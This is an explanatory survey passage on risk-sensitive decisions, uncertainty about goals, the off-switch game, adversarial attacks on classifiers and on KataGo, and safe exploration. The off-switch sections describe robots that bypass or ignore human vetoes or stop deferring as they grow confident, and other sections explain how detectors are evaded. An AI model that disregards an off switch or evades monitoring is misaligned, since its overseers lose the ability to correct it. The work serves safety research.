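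### Expected value, worst case and CVaR

Expected value treats one loss of 100 and 100 losses of 1 as equally bad. An agent could instead choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad, but Majumdar and Pavone (2017) point out in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that a car that aimed never to crash would never leave the garage. They recommend a family of risk measures that includes both of these rules and many in between, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst fraction α of cases.

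For the cleaning robot, let w = 1 − p be the chance of a wrong action. If w is at most α, the worst fraction α of outcomes contains all the wrong actions and some right ones, so

CVaR of acting = 1 − 21w/α.

If w is larger than α, the worst fraction contains only wrong actions, and CVaR is −20. Asking is worth −0.5 under every criterion.

| Criterion | Acting at p = 0.99 | Acting at p = 0.97 | Acting at p = 0.59 | Act only above |
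|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.79 | 0.37 | −7.61 | 0.929 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | −0.05 | −2.15 | −20 | 0.986 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | −3.20 | −11.60 | −20 | 0.996 |
| Worst case | −20 | −20 | −20 | Never, unless certain |

At p = 0.97, CVaR over the worst 20 per cent of outcomes is −2.15, the same as the overconfident robot's average when it reported 0.97 but was right 85 per cent of the time. The two match because averaging over the worst fifth of outcomes is equivalent to assuming that the chance of error might be five times what was stated, which here means 15 per cent instead of 3. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), a survey, describes a class of measures, including CVaR, that can each be seen as the worst expected value over a set of probability distributions. CVaR can therefore protect against overconfidence if the designer guesses how overconfident the agent is.

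The worst-case rule does badly when the robot is reliable. Over 1,000 cases in which the robot is right 99 per cent of the time, the expected-value robot gains 790 points, while the worst-case robot asks every time and loses 500. CVaR also can't distinguish familiar cases from unfamiliar ones. In the earlier mixture, a robot using the worst 20 per cent would see 0.95 in every case, ask every time and lose 500 points, ten times as much as the robot that always acted.

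Two other common measures ignore the size of the worst losses. Value at risk is the outcome at the edge of the worst fraction α. If α is 5 per cent and the chance of error is 3 per cent, value at risk is 1, the value of a right action, and it would still be 1 if an error were worth −20 million. A limit on the probability of an accident also ignores how bad the accident is. Majumdar and Pavone note that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision, replaced value at risk with CVaR for market risk.

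Another proposed rule suits fleets of robots. If two costs always rise and fall together, their combined risk should equal the sum of their separate risks, with no reduction for diversification. Robots that share a policy also share its mistakes, so their combined risk should get little or no such reduction.

### Uncertainty about the goal

An agent may also be unsure what its designers want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. She writes a reward that favours short routes that avoid the grass where possible. In use, the robot meets lava, which Alice never thought of. The reward for crossing lava is therefore arbitrary, and the robot may drive into it.

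Their solution is to treat the reward Alice wrote as evidence of what she wanted. Let w̃ be the weights in her written reward, w* the weights she intended, and M̃ the training environment. If φ(ξ) lists the features of a route ξ, such as how much of each terrain it crosses, the model is

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ) | w̃, M̃]),

where β represents how good Alice is at designing rewards. In words, Alice probably wrote a reward that produces good routes, by her own standards, in the environment she had in mind. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate w*. Since the training environment had no lava, every possible weight on lava would have led to the same routes there, so the robot should conclude that it does not know what Alice thinks of lava.

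A robot that knows it is uncertain about the value of lava may still cross it. Suppose it thinks the lava might be worth −10, 0 or 10 points, each equally likely, and that the short cut saves 1 point. The lava's average value is zero, so crossing has an expected value 1 point higher than going round, and the robot crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot choose the route with the best worst-case value. In the worst case, crossing is 9 points worse than going round, so the robot goes round.

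The expected-value robot would also stay out of the lava at first if it could ask Alice what the lava was worth and lose only 0.5 points for asking. It would then go round for a gain of 0 if the lava was worth −10, and otherwise cross for a gain of 1 or 11. These gains average 4, or 3.5 after subtracting the 0.5 points for asking, compared with 1 for crossing without asking. Uncertainty about the goal affects an agent that maximises expected value only if the agent can learn more before it commits to an action.

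Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the worst-case version on grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and about 5 per cent of each test map was lava. The robot entered lava much less often than one that simply maximised the written reward. This was still true when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each cell. Results were worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

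Because the method is cautious, the robot avoids anything new, even what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". The method also needs a baseline for comparing uncertain rewards. If the baseline is the robot's starting position, the robot tends to stay there when in doubt, which is only as safe as stopping is. The candidate rewards must also include a reasonable approximation of the true one, so possibilities nobody considered remain a problem here too.

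### The off-switch game

Plaut argues that an agent designed to be uncertain about its objective has an incentive to ask for help, because the answer tells it more about that objective. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, made a similar argument about letting people turn a robot off. Their robot can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can propose the action and wait while the person either approves it or switches the robot off. The action's value to the person is U, which the robot does not know. A rational person approves if U is at least zero, so the robot's gain from waiting is

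Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The robot's expected gain from letting the person veto an action is never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks that U, the action's value to the person, might be either above or below zero. The robot wants what the person wants, so it does better if the person can veto a bad action.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with a robot that might book an expensive hotel for its user. In the table, every value in the stated range is equally likely.

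| Robot's belief about U | Book at once | Ask first | Gain from asking | Rate of misleading answers that removes the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |

The more confident robot gains little by asking. If just over 1 per cent of answers are misleading, because the robot mishears or the user doesn't know what she wants, it does better by booking without asking. A small penalty for asking would have the same effect. A robot therefore has less reason to defer as it learns more about a person's preferences.

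One reply is that this is how a sensible assistant should behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch. A robot whose confidence is justified loses little by not asking, but people want an off switch mainly for cases in which that confidence is misplaced. Neth points out that the game was supposed to spare designers from specifying the right reward function. If the robot defers only when its initial beliefs are reasonable, designers have to specify the right beliefs instead, which is presumably just as hard.

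*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can make a robot disregard a person's orders. A risky plan is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error that makes it calculate the value as 2 + 52θ. When θ is 1, the faulty robot calculates a gain of 54 and carries out the plan whatever the person orders, losing 50. This happens in 5 per cent of cases, so the average loss across all cases is 2.5 points, which is more than a person can ever gain from the game. Hard-coding the robot to obey an off switch helps, unless the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works, but a switch that the robot may choose to ignore does not.

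The robot may also have good reason to bypass a perfectly rational person. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant whose code for deleting files is compatible with only one version of the operating system, either the old or the new. Only the assistant knows which version the code suits, and only the user knows which version she has.

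| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | 5 |

All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the user should approve only if she has the new version, and the average is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Letting the assistant tell the user everything it has observed would remove the need to bypass her. But Garber and colleagues also found that partial remedies can backfire, because giving the person more information sometimes makes the assistant defer less.

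Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from, so designers cannot solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a fine balance between a robot that is too sure to defer and one that asks too often to be worth having.

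Risk aversion, which kept the robot out of the lava, can also discourage deference. Neth notes that some agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes will refuse free information because it might mislead them. A robot that considered only the worst case would not book the hotel or even ask about it, because a mistaken approval could lead to a loss of 10, whereas doing nothing is worth zero.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks separate safety rewards above the reward for the task, so the agent rules out catastrophic actions and tampering with its off switch before it considers the task. The agent could then accept being switched off even if it were certain of its goal. But designers would have to identify the catastrophic actions correctly, including in situations they had not foreseen.

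## Failing gracefully when someone chooses the inputs

The decision rules so far weigh each outcome by its probability. That works when an agent encounters situations by chance, but not when an adversary, like the vandal with the printed doormat, can pick a rare failure and repeat it.

The cleaning robot asks for help whenever its confidence is below 0.929, so the vandal needs a floor on which the robot is wrong but at least that confident. Calibration does not rule out such floors. When a calibrated robot states 0.99 confidence, it is still wrong in 1 per cent of cases, and the vandal searches for those cases.

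### Small changes and arbitrary inputs

Most research on such attacks deals with small perturbations. The attacker starts from a natural input x, such as an ordinary photograph, and may replace it with any x′ for which d(x, x′) ≤ ε. The distance d might count the pixels that differ or measure the largest change to any one pixel. If ε is small enough, a person sees the same picture. Researchers call x′ an adversarial example if it is within ε of x and the classifier gets it wrong.

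The robust error rate is the share of natural inputs for which at least one x′ within ε gets a wrong label. A classifier with an ordinary error rate of 1 per cent can have a robust error rate of 100 per cent, because a single mislabelled x′ is enough for an input to count as an error.

Unrestricted adversarial inputs need not resemble any natural input. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of spammers who get explicit images past a filter by laying a large coloured rectangle over them. The alteration is obvious, and too large to fall within any small perturbation bound ε. An opponent in a game can make legal moves that lead to a position the other player misjudges, without altering the input at all.

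### Can a system notice the attack?

A system that cannot classify an altered image correctly might still detect the alteration and abstain, which would often be enough for a graceful failure. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten proposed detectors against three kinds of attacker. One did not know the detector existed, one knew its type and training procedure, and one knew everything about it.

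The fully informed attacker beat all ten detectors. Five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and the other two helped only on simple images. Two of the ten used extra training to recognise altered images of handwritten digits, and caught about 98 per cent of them when the attacker was unaware of the detector. The informed attacker evaded both every time, with changes only about 10 per cent larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

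One detector estimated uncertainty by running the network 30 times with random parts switched off, and it rejected an image if the answers varied too much. It caught 95 per cent of the uninformed attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs. An attack designed for the detector succeeded 98 per cent of the time, although on the photographs it needed changes about five times as large, which people still could not see. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

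The altered images did not necessarily register as unusual, either. Another of the ten detectors measured how typical an image was of the class the network had assigned to it. On the photographs, the altered version scored as more typical than the original 80 per cent of the time, so an agent that falls back only when an input seems unfamiliar would have continued as normal.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

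*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a more general reason to doubt detectors than the failure of ten of them, which does not show that an eleventh would fail. A detector is robust on an input x up to distance ε if it classifies x correctly and, for every x′ within ε of x, either gives the right label or rejects x′. Tramèr proved that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust up to ε/2.

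The classifier first runs the detector on its input, x′, and uses the detector's label if it gives one. If the detector rejects x′, the classifier searches all the inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and uses the detector's label for that input.

To see why this works, suppose a photograph of carpet sits at 0 on a line and the detector is robust on it up to a distance of 8. An attacker moves the photograph to 4, where the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 0 to 8 for an input the detector accepts, and it must find one because the detector accepts the original photograph at 0. Any such input is within 8 of the original, where the detector never gives a wrong label, so the classifier answers "carpet". The same argument shows that an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

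The search is far too slow to run on a neural network, so the result does not provide a usable classifier. But the classifier would need no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that data limits robust classifiers more than computing power does. A claim to have a strong detector is therefore about as surprising as a claim to have a classifier that withstands changes half as large. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any then known. One detector's reported robust accuracy was 75 per cent, while the best classifier reached 30 per cent against changes half as large. Most of the developers had not tested against attackers who adapted to the detector.

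That is a test of plausibility and doesn't prove that any particular detector fails. For defences with mathematical guarantees, though, the figures match closely. The best such classifier was provably right on 39 per cent of photographs under changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, and a detector achieved 37 per cent at 8/255. The theorem also works in reverse, again with a slow construction, so letting a system abstain roughly doubles the change it can withstand.

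### What abstention can guarantee

Goldwasser and colleagues obtained a guarantee that holds for any test inputs, however different from the training data. The learner receives n labelled examples and chooses a rule h that fits them. An attacker who knows h and the learning algorithm then takes n ordinary test inputs and replaces any number of them with inputs of their choice. Finally, the learner sees the whole altered batch, without labels, and decides which inputs to answer.

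Their algorithm looks for another rule that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the batch. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two disagree, and it repeats this until no such rule remains. For the cleaning robot, "solvent is safe on every floor" and "solvent is safe except on carpet" fit the factory data equally well. If half the batch is carpet, the robot abstains on all of it. Answering only when every rule that fits the training data agrees is stricter, and can force a learner to decline everything. This algorithm ignores disagreements that affect no more than a fraction ε of the batch.

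The errors stay low because the true rule is one of the candidates. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the inputs it still answered, the true rule would disagree with it there, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Needless abstentions stay low because the algorithm never rejects a training example, and the ordinary test inputs come from the same distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the batch that the learner gets wrong and the share of the original, unaltered inputs that it would reject are both at most

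ε* = √((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ),

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the class of rules can fit. With d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, ε* is about 6 per cent. Halving it takes a little over four times as much data. Without an attacker, the error would shrink roughly in proportion to d/n, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no method can avoid the slower rate in general.

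The learner may also abstain on the altered inputs. If the attacker replaces 30 per cent of the batch, the learner may decline up to 36 per cent of it. The theorem assumes that some rule in the class is always right. If the best rule is wrong 1 per cent of the time, no method can guarantee that errors under attack and needless abstentions both stay below about 3.5 per cent.

Seeing the whole batch of inputs matters because an attacker can otherwise repeat a single error indefinitely. In an experiment with handwritten letters, the attacker found one misread example of each of eight letters and filled half the test set with near-copies. SelectiveNet, an existing method that judges each input separately, had an error rate of 77 per cent on this set. Its error rate was under 1 per cent when that half consisted of capital letters, which nobody had chosen to fool it. A simplified version of the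 new algorithm kept errors and needless abstentions low on both sets.

This does not conflict with Tramèr's theorem, which compares the difficulty of two tasks without showing that either is impossible. Tramèr's detector has to judge each input alone, and a single bad neighbour counts as a failure on that photograph, whereas Goldwasser's learner can compare inputs with one another and may get a few of them wrong. Goldwasser's guarantee is useful only for fairly simple classes of rules. With d = 1 million, which is modest for a neural network, an ε* of 6 per cent would take about 20 billion labelled examples.

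An agent can rarely wait to collect a batch of inputs before acting. A fleet of cleaning robots could review the day's floors each evening and stop a vandal's trick from working a second time. But a car that has just hit something has to decide immediately what to do, and a guarantee about the average over many cases does not limit the harm in that one.

### A superhuman player and a weak opponent

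Go is a good test of whether great skill brings robustness. Two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a player captures the opponent's stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo, an open-source program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. About 64 visits are enough to make it superhuman.

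Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not see inside it, and could attack only by playing legal moves. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 97 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move and 72 per cent at 10 million, at which a move can take over an hour on good home hardware.

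The adversary is a poor Go player. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, a novice on the research team beat it convincingly. The adversary beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger that human players easily see. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

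An earlier adversary had won by inducing KataGo to end the game too soon. With a hand-written rule to prevent this, KataGo lost none of 1,000 games to that adversary. The next round of training then produced an adversary that used the ring attack.

KataGo's developer then added ring positions to its training. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but a retrained one won again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later networks and two further defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first defence was nine rounds of training in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of this work, adds a result for deeper search. Every row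 in the table below except the first two involves an adversary trained against the defence.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
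| December 2023, against a new attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder to find, and deeper search often helped a good deal. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and they think that training on enough different attacks might eventually work. However, the defences did not generalise to new attacks. The newer rings differed from the old ones in size and in the stones inside them. These differences matter little to a human defender, but each variation gave the network trouble again.

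The transformer result rules out the explanation that convolutional networks cannot follow a large ring around the board. The most likely remaining cause is self-play, in which a program trains only against opponents that share its blind spots. If so, Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. But Go also favours the defender in some respects, because an attacker has few options compared with someone who can put anything in front of a robot.

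The most recent published win rates for trained adversaries appear to be against KataGo's May 2024 network. KataGo has since become stronger. According to its training site, the project released its first official version with transformer networks in July 2026 and began using them for self-play in August. The site's ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they don't measure how KataGo performs against an adversary that can beat it but loses to amateurs.

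Two events in the summer of 2026 show how different ordinary playing strength is from resistance to this attack. In July Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). Shin had a two-stone head start and five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). A month later the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could beat the best programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them a nine-stone head start (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His claim matches what the expert on Wang's team had done, though it was not a test of the new networks.

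### How the losses failed the conditions

KataGo's losses violated the visibility condition more clearly than the other three conditions for failing gracefully. In a typical loss to the original adversary, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. A rule that called for human help below 95 per cent confidence would not have triggered until then. The adversary had been trained only to win, not to keep KataGo confident. An attacker facing an agent that asks for help when uncertain would have a reason to keep it confident as well.

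The network could not recover within the game because the warning came too late to save the stones, and losing them decided the result. The developer retrained the network between games, but retraining a robot after it had flooded a server room would not undo the damage.

Whether the failure was proportionate depends on how we measure a position's distance from familiar ones. Wang and colleagues compared a ring position with one that differed by a single stone and had no ring. If we measure distance in stones, the ring position is very close to familiar ones, and losing the whole game there exceeds any modest bound. It is much further away if we measure by how rarely rings occur in self-play. The limit on harm is the only condition these games cannot test, because the worst possible outcome in Go is a lost game.

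### Attacks on caution

An attacker may also want the agent to abstain. This is usually easier than causing a confident error because any sufficiently strange input will do, and it is easier still when the agent is more cautious. For example, someone who knows that a delivery robot freezes when confused can stop it wherever they like. Thieves can exploit a lock that opens in a power cut in the same way, by cutting the power.

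Neither theorem guarantees protection against this. Tramèr's definition counts rejecting an altered input as a success, even if the change is tiny and anyone could still read the image. If needless rejection counted as a failure, the detector would have to meet the same standard as an ordinary robust classifier, and being able to abstain would give it no advantage. In principle, the search in Tramèr's proof could recover the right answer for changes of up to ε/2, but it is too slow to be practical.

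Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem keeps false rejections, which are abstentions on inputs the attacker left alone, below ε* however cleverly the attacker chooses the rest. But it does not limit the time people need to deal with abstentions. A fleet can overwhelm its staff without any attacker, and an attacker can cause this on purpose. In the earlier example, 50 cleaning robots sent a total of 10 requests an hour to staff who could answer 20. If an attacker provokes 11 more requests an hour, the queue grows, and robots on untouched floors have to wait too.

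A flood of requests can also make the other kind of attack easier, in which the attacker wants the robot to make a harmful error. The robot's threshold of 0.929 assumed a penalty of 0.5 points for asking. If delays raise the penalty to 2.15 points, the threshold that maximises expected value falls to 0.85. The robot is then right to act in cases where it would previously have asked, which gives the attacker more inputs to choose from. Designers can make this harder by capping the number of requests that any one place or person can trigger, so that a vandal in one corridor cannot occupy the staff for the whole building. They can also give the robot a fallback that needs no staff, such as leaving the floor dirty and moving on, wherever that does little harm.

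## How safe exploration is defined

An agent that takes its fallback whenever it is unsure never finds out whether it needed to. If the cleaning robot leaves every unfamiliar floor dirty, it will never learn how to clean carpet. To learn by trial and error, an agent sometimes has to take actions whose results it cannot predict, some of which may do harm. Safe exploration keeps that harm within a stated limit. Researchers have proposed several kinds of limit, which permit very different behaviour.

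The usual exploration methods set no safety limit. In ε-greedy exploration, the agent takes a random action a fraction ε of the time and otherwise takes the one that looks best. Suppose ε is 10 per cent and a robot can move in four directions. Each time it has to move while beside a stairwell, it has a 2.5 per cent chance of going over the edge, and over 40 such moves the chance of a fall rises to 64 per cent. R-MAX, another standard method, explores more deliberately. It adds a bonus, equal to the largest possible reward, to every action the agent does not yet know well. A robot that has never gone over the edge would therefore rate doing so among its best options.

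García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most exploration methods in reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) ignore risk. They define safe reinforcement learning as methods that ensure reasonable performance or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". This definition is very broad because a method can qualify by being safe only during deployment, even if it destroys 100 robots while learning. A 2009 helicopter-control competition likewise judged programs only on how well they flew after they had finished learning.

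### States from which damage is inevitable

A narrower definition came from engineers at Siemens who wanted learning agents to control industrial plants. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) call a transition between states fatal if its reward falls below a threshold τ. A state is supercritical if no policy starting there can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition. A state is critical if the agent can still avoid a fatal transition but has at least one action that might cause one or lead to a supercritical state. All other states are safe.

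The supercritical category is useful because damage can become inevitable before anything looks wrong. In the paper's simplified gas turbine, more fuel gives more power but also causes humming that can damage the machine. Fuel ranges from 0 to 1, and the controller can change it by up to 0.05 per step. Each step multiplies the humming by roughly 2f, where f is the new fuel level. With fuel at 0.95 and humming at 2, the reward is about 3.5, far above the fatal threshold of −1. Even if the controller then cuts fuel as fast as it can, the humming rises to 3.6, 6.1 and then 9.8, and the reward falls below the threshold on the third step, to about −1.15.

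An action counts as fatal here if it has any chance of causing a fatal transition. This definition is too strict for many real machines. If a rare gust could bring down a helicopter at any moment, every state in the air is supercritical and the helicopter is never allowed to take off.

### Being able to get home

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, allowed for bad luck in their definition of safety. They noticed that exploration methods with strong guarantees usually assume ergodicity, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. The agent can then eventually undo every mistake. Most physical systems are not ergodic. A crashed helicopter cannot take off again, and a skier can get stuck in a valley that has no lift.

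Textbooks often use a stricter definition of ergodicity. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) states that it requires every fixed policy to lead the agent to a single set of states that it keeps revisiting, wherever it starts. A row of rooms with unlocked doors meets Moldovan and Abbeel's definition but not this one, because an agent whose policy is to stay put will remain in whichever room it started in. Moldovan and Abbeel's weaker definition is the relevant one for safety because it concerns whether a way back exists.

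Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy δ-safe if the agent, stopped at any time, could return home with probability at least δ. Let s₀ be the home state, π_o the outward policy, T the time of the recall and S_T the state the agent has reached by then. B is 1 if the agent gets back to s₀ and 0 otherwise. The agent does not know the true transition probabilities P, but it has a belief β that gives a probability to each version of the environment. The policy π_o is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_r such that

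E_β E^P_{s₀, π_o} [ E^P_{S_T, π_r} [B] ] ≥ δ.

The innermost expectation is the agent's chance of getting home from where it is when it is recalled. The next one averages over the places it may have reached by then, and E_β averages over the versions of the environment. Suppose that nine times in ten the robot is on level floor when it is recalled, and it can always get home from there. Otherwise it is at the bottom of a ramp that it has an even chance of climbing. Its chance of getting home is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, so the policy is δ-safe for any δ up to 0.95.

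### Three simpler definitions that fail

The formula is complicated, but Moldovan and Abbeel gave counter-examples to three simpler candidates. The cleaning robot can illustrate the same points.

Safety has to be a property of policies, so it cannot be defined by labelling some states and actions unsafe and forbidding them. Suppose a robot has to cross a slippery ramp, and each crossing has a 10 per cent chance of breaking it. If it goes over and back once, it gets home with probability 0.9² = 0.81. If it makes the round trip twice, the probability is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. If the required probability of getting home, δ, is 0.8, only the single trip is safe, even though both plans use the same states and actions.

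The formula requires a single return policy for all versions of the environment, so it correctly treats the existence of a way home in every version as insufficient. For example, the robot might go through a door that locks behind it, into a hall where one exit leads home and the other down a shaft. If the robot does not know which is which, it has only an even chance of taking the way home, even though one certainly exists.

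The last candidate averages all the versions into one environment and checks safety there. Suppose a door on the way back is equally likely to open at a push or to be permanently locked. In the averaged environment, each push works half the time, so the robot gets through within ten pushes 99.9 per cent of the time. In reality, the robot gets stuck half the time, no matter how often it pushes.

### A stricter constraint that a computer can handle

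The exact condition is also hard to compute. Moldovan and Abbeel proved this by turning a standard logic problem, 3SAT, into a maze. A 3SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C". In the maze, each clause becomes a stage with three ways through, each open only if its part of the clause is true. The agent stands at the far end and treats every choice of values as equally likely. It has some chance of getting home only if at least one choice opens a way through every stage and so solves the logic problem. Deciding whether δ-safe policies exist is therefore NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also solve 3SAT and every other problem in the class NP quickly.

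Their way round this uses the averaged environment after all, but with a penalty wherever the agent is unsure what an action will do. If p is the average of P under the belief, the penalty is

σ(s, a) = Σ_{s′} E_β [ min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)) ].

They proved that the chance of getting home, calculated in the averaged environment with these penalties, is never higher than the true chance, so a policy that meets the new constraint also meets the original one.

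For the door that may be locked for good, the penalty is −0.5 per push. The calculated chance v of getting through satisfies v = −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5v, so v = 0, although the true chance is 0.5. If the robot is 99 per cent sure that the door opens, v is 0.98 and the true chance is 0.99. In both cases the calculated chance of failure is twice the true one, and Moldovan and Abbeel found the same factor of two in their experiments. The method makes the safety guarantee computable, but it rules out some exploration that would have been safe enough.

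The planner first finds the return policy with the best calculated chance of getting home from each state. It then finds the outward policy that earns the largest exploration bonus while keeping the calculated chance of return at or above δ. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, solves both problems efficiently.

### The rover and the crater

Moldovan and Abbeel tried this on a simulated rover that explored a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using real terrain data. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb slopes of only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it could not leave. They measured how much each explorer reduced its uncertainty (the entropy of its height map) in 15,000 steps.

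| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The explorer without a constraint learned the least because it soon drove into a crater and stayed there. An explorer that required a level of 0.98 in the averaged environment, without the penalties, did just as badly. No policy could meet a level of 1.0 on this terrain.

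Safety and learning went together here because the thing that endangered the rover also ended its exploration. They need not go together in other tasks. A cleaning robot could ruin carpets and still drive back to its charger, and a δ-safety constraint on its location would not stop it. δ also limits the risk only within each plan, because the algorithm replans after every step and takes the rover's current square as the new home. Small risks could therefore add up over 15,000 steps.

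Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object to reversibility as a criterion because it rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. For example, a robot that permanently removes a stain cannot return the room to its stained state. If designers only require the robot to be able to return to a particular place, it may remove the stain, but it may also ruin the carpet. Requiring it to be able to restore the full state of the room would forbid both. Designers could instead choose which changes the robot must be able to undo, but that comes close to writing a list of harms by hand.

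### A cap on average cost

Ray and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the field should standardise on the constrained MDP, a framework from Eitan Altman's 1999 book. It separates the task from the safety requirements. Besides the reward there are cost functions c₁, …, c_k, each with a threshold dᵢ, and the agent looks for the policy that solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_{cᵢ}(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i,

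where J_r(π) is typically the expected total reward in an episode and J_{cᵢ}(π) the expected total of cost i.

Constraints let designers specify an acceptable outcome instead of a penalty. OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for trips and pays a fine for collisions. Suppose a trip earns 10, and reckless driving gets the car four extra trips for every collision. Any fine below 40 then makes reckless driving profitable, and the designers would have to know this before training. With a constraint, they state the collision rate they will accept, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

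A cap on expected cost limits only the average, so a policy can meet it and still crash. A policy that crashes in 1 per cent of episodes, at a cost of 10 each time, has an expected cost of 0.1 per episode and so meets a cap of 0.1. Over 1,000 episodes it will crash about ten times, and its chance of never crashing is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

Averages per episode are especially misleading when a crash destroys the agent. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where somebody destroys the robot on 1 per cent of trips. The safe route takes 20 steps. On average, the direct route earns about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80. But a destroyed robot earns nothing on later trips, and once that loss is counted, the safe route has the higher expected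 total from the 23rd trip onwards.

A cap on expected cost can still limit the chance of disaster if designers set it for the whole run and make it tight enough. The probability of at least one crash is never more than the expected number of crashes. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses this inequality to relate the two kinds of limit. Capping the expected number of crashes across 1,000 episodes at 0.01 keeps the chance of any crash at or below 1 per cent. In the example, that lowers the cap per episode from 0.1 to 0.00001.

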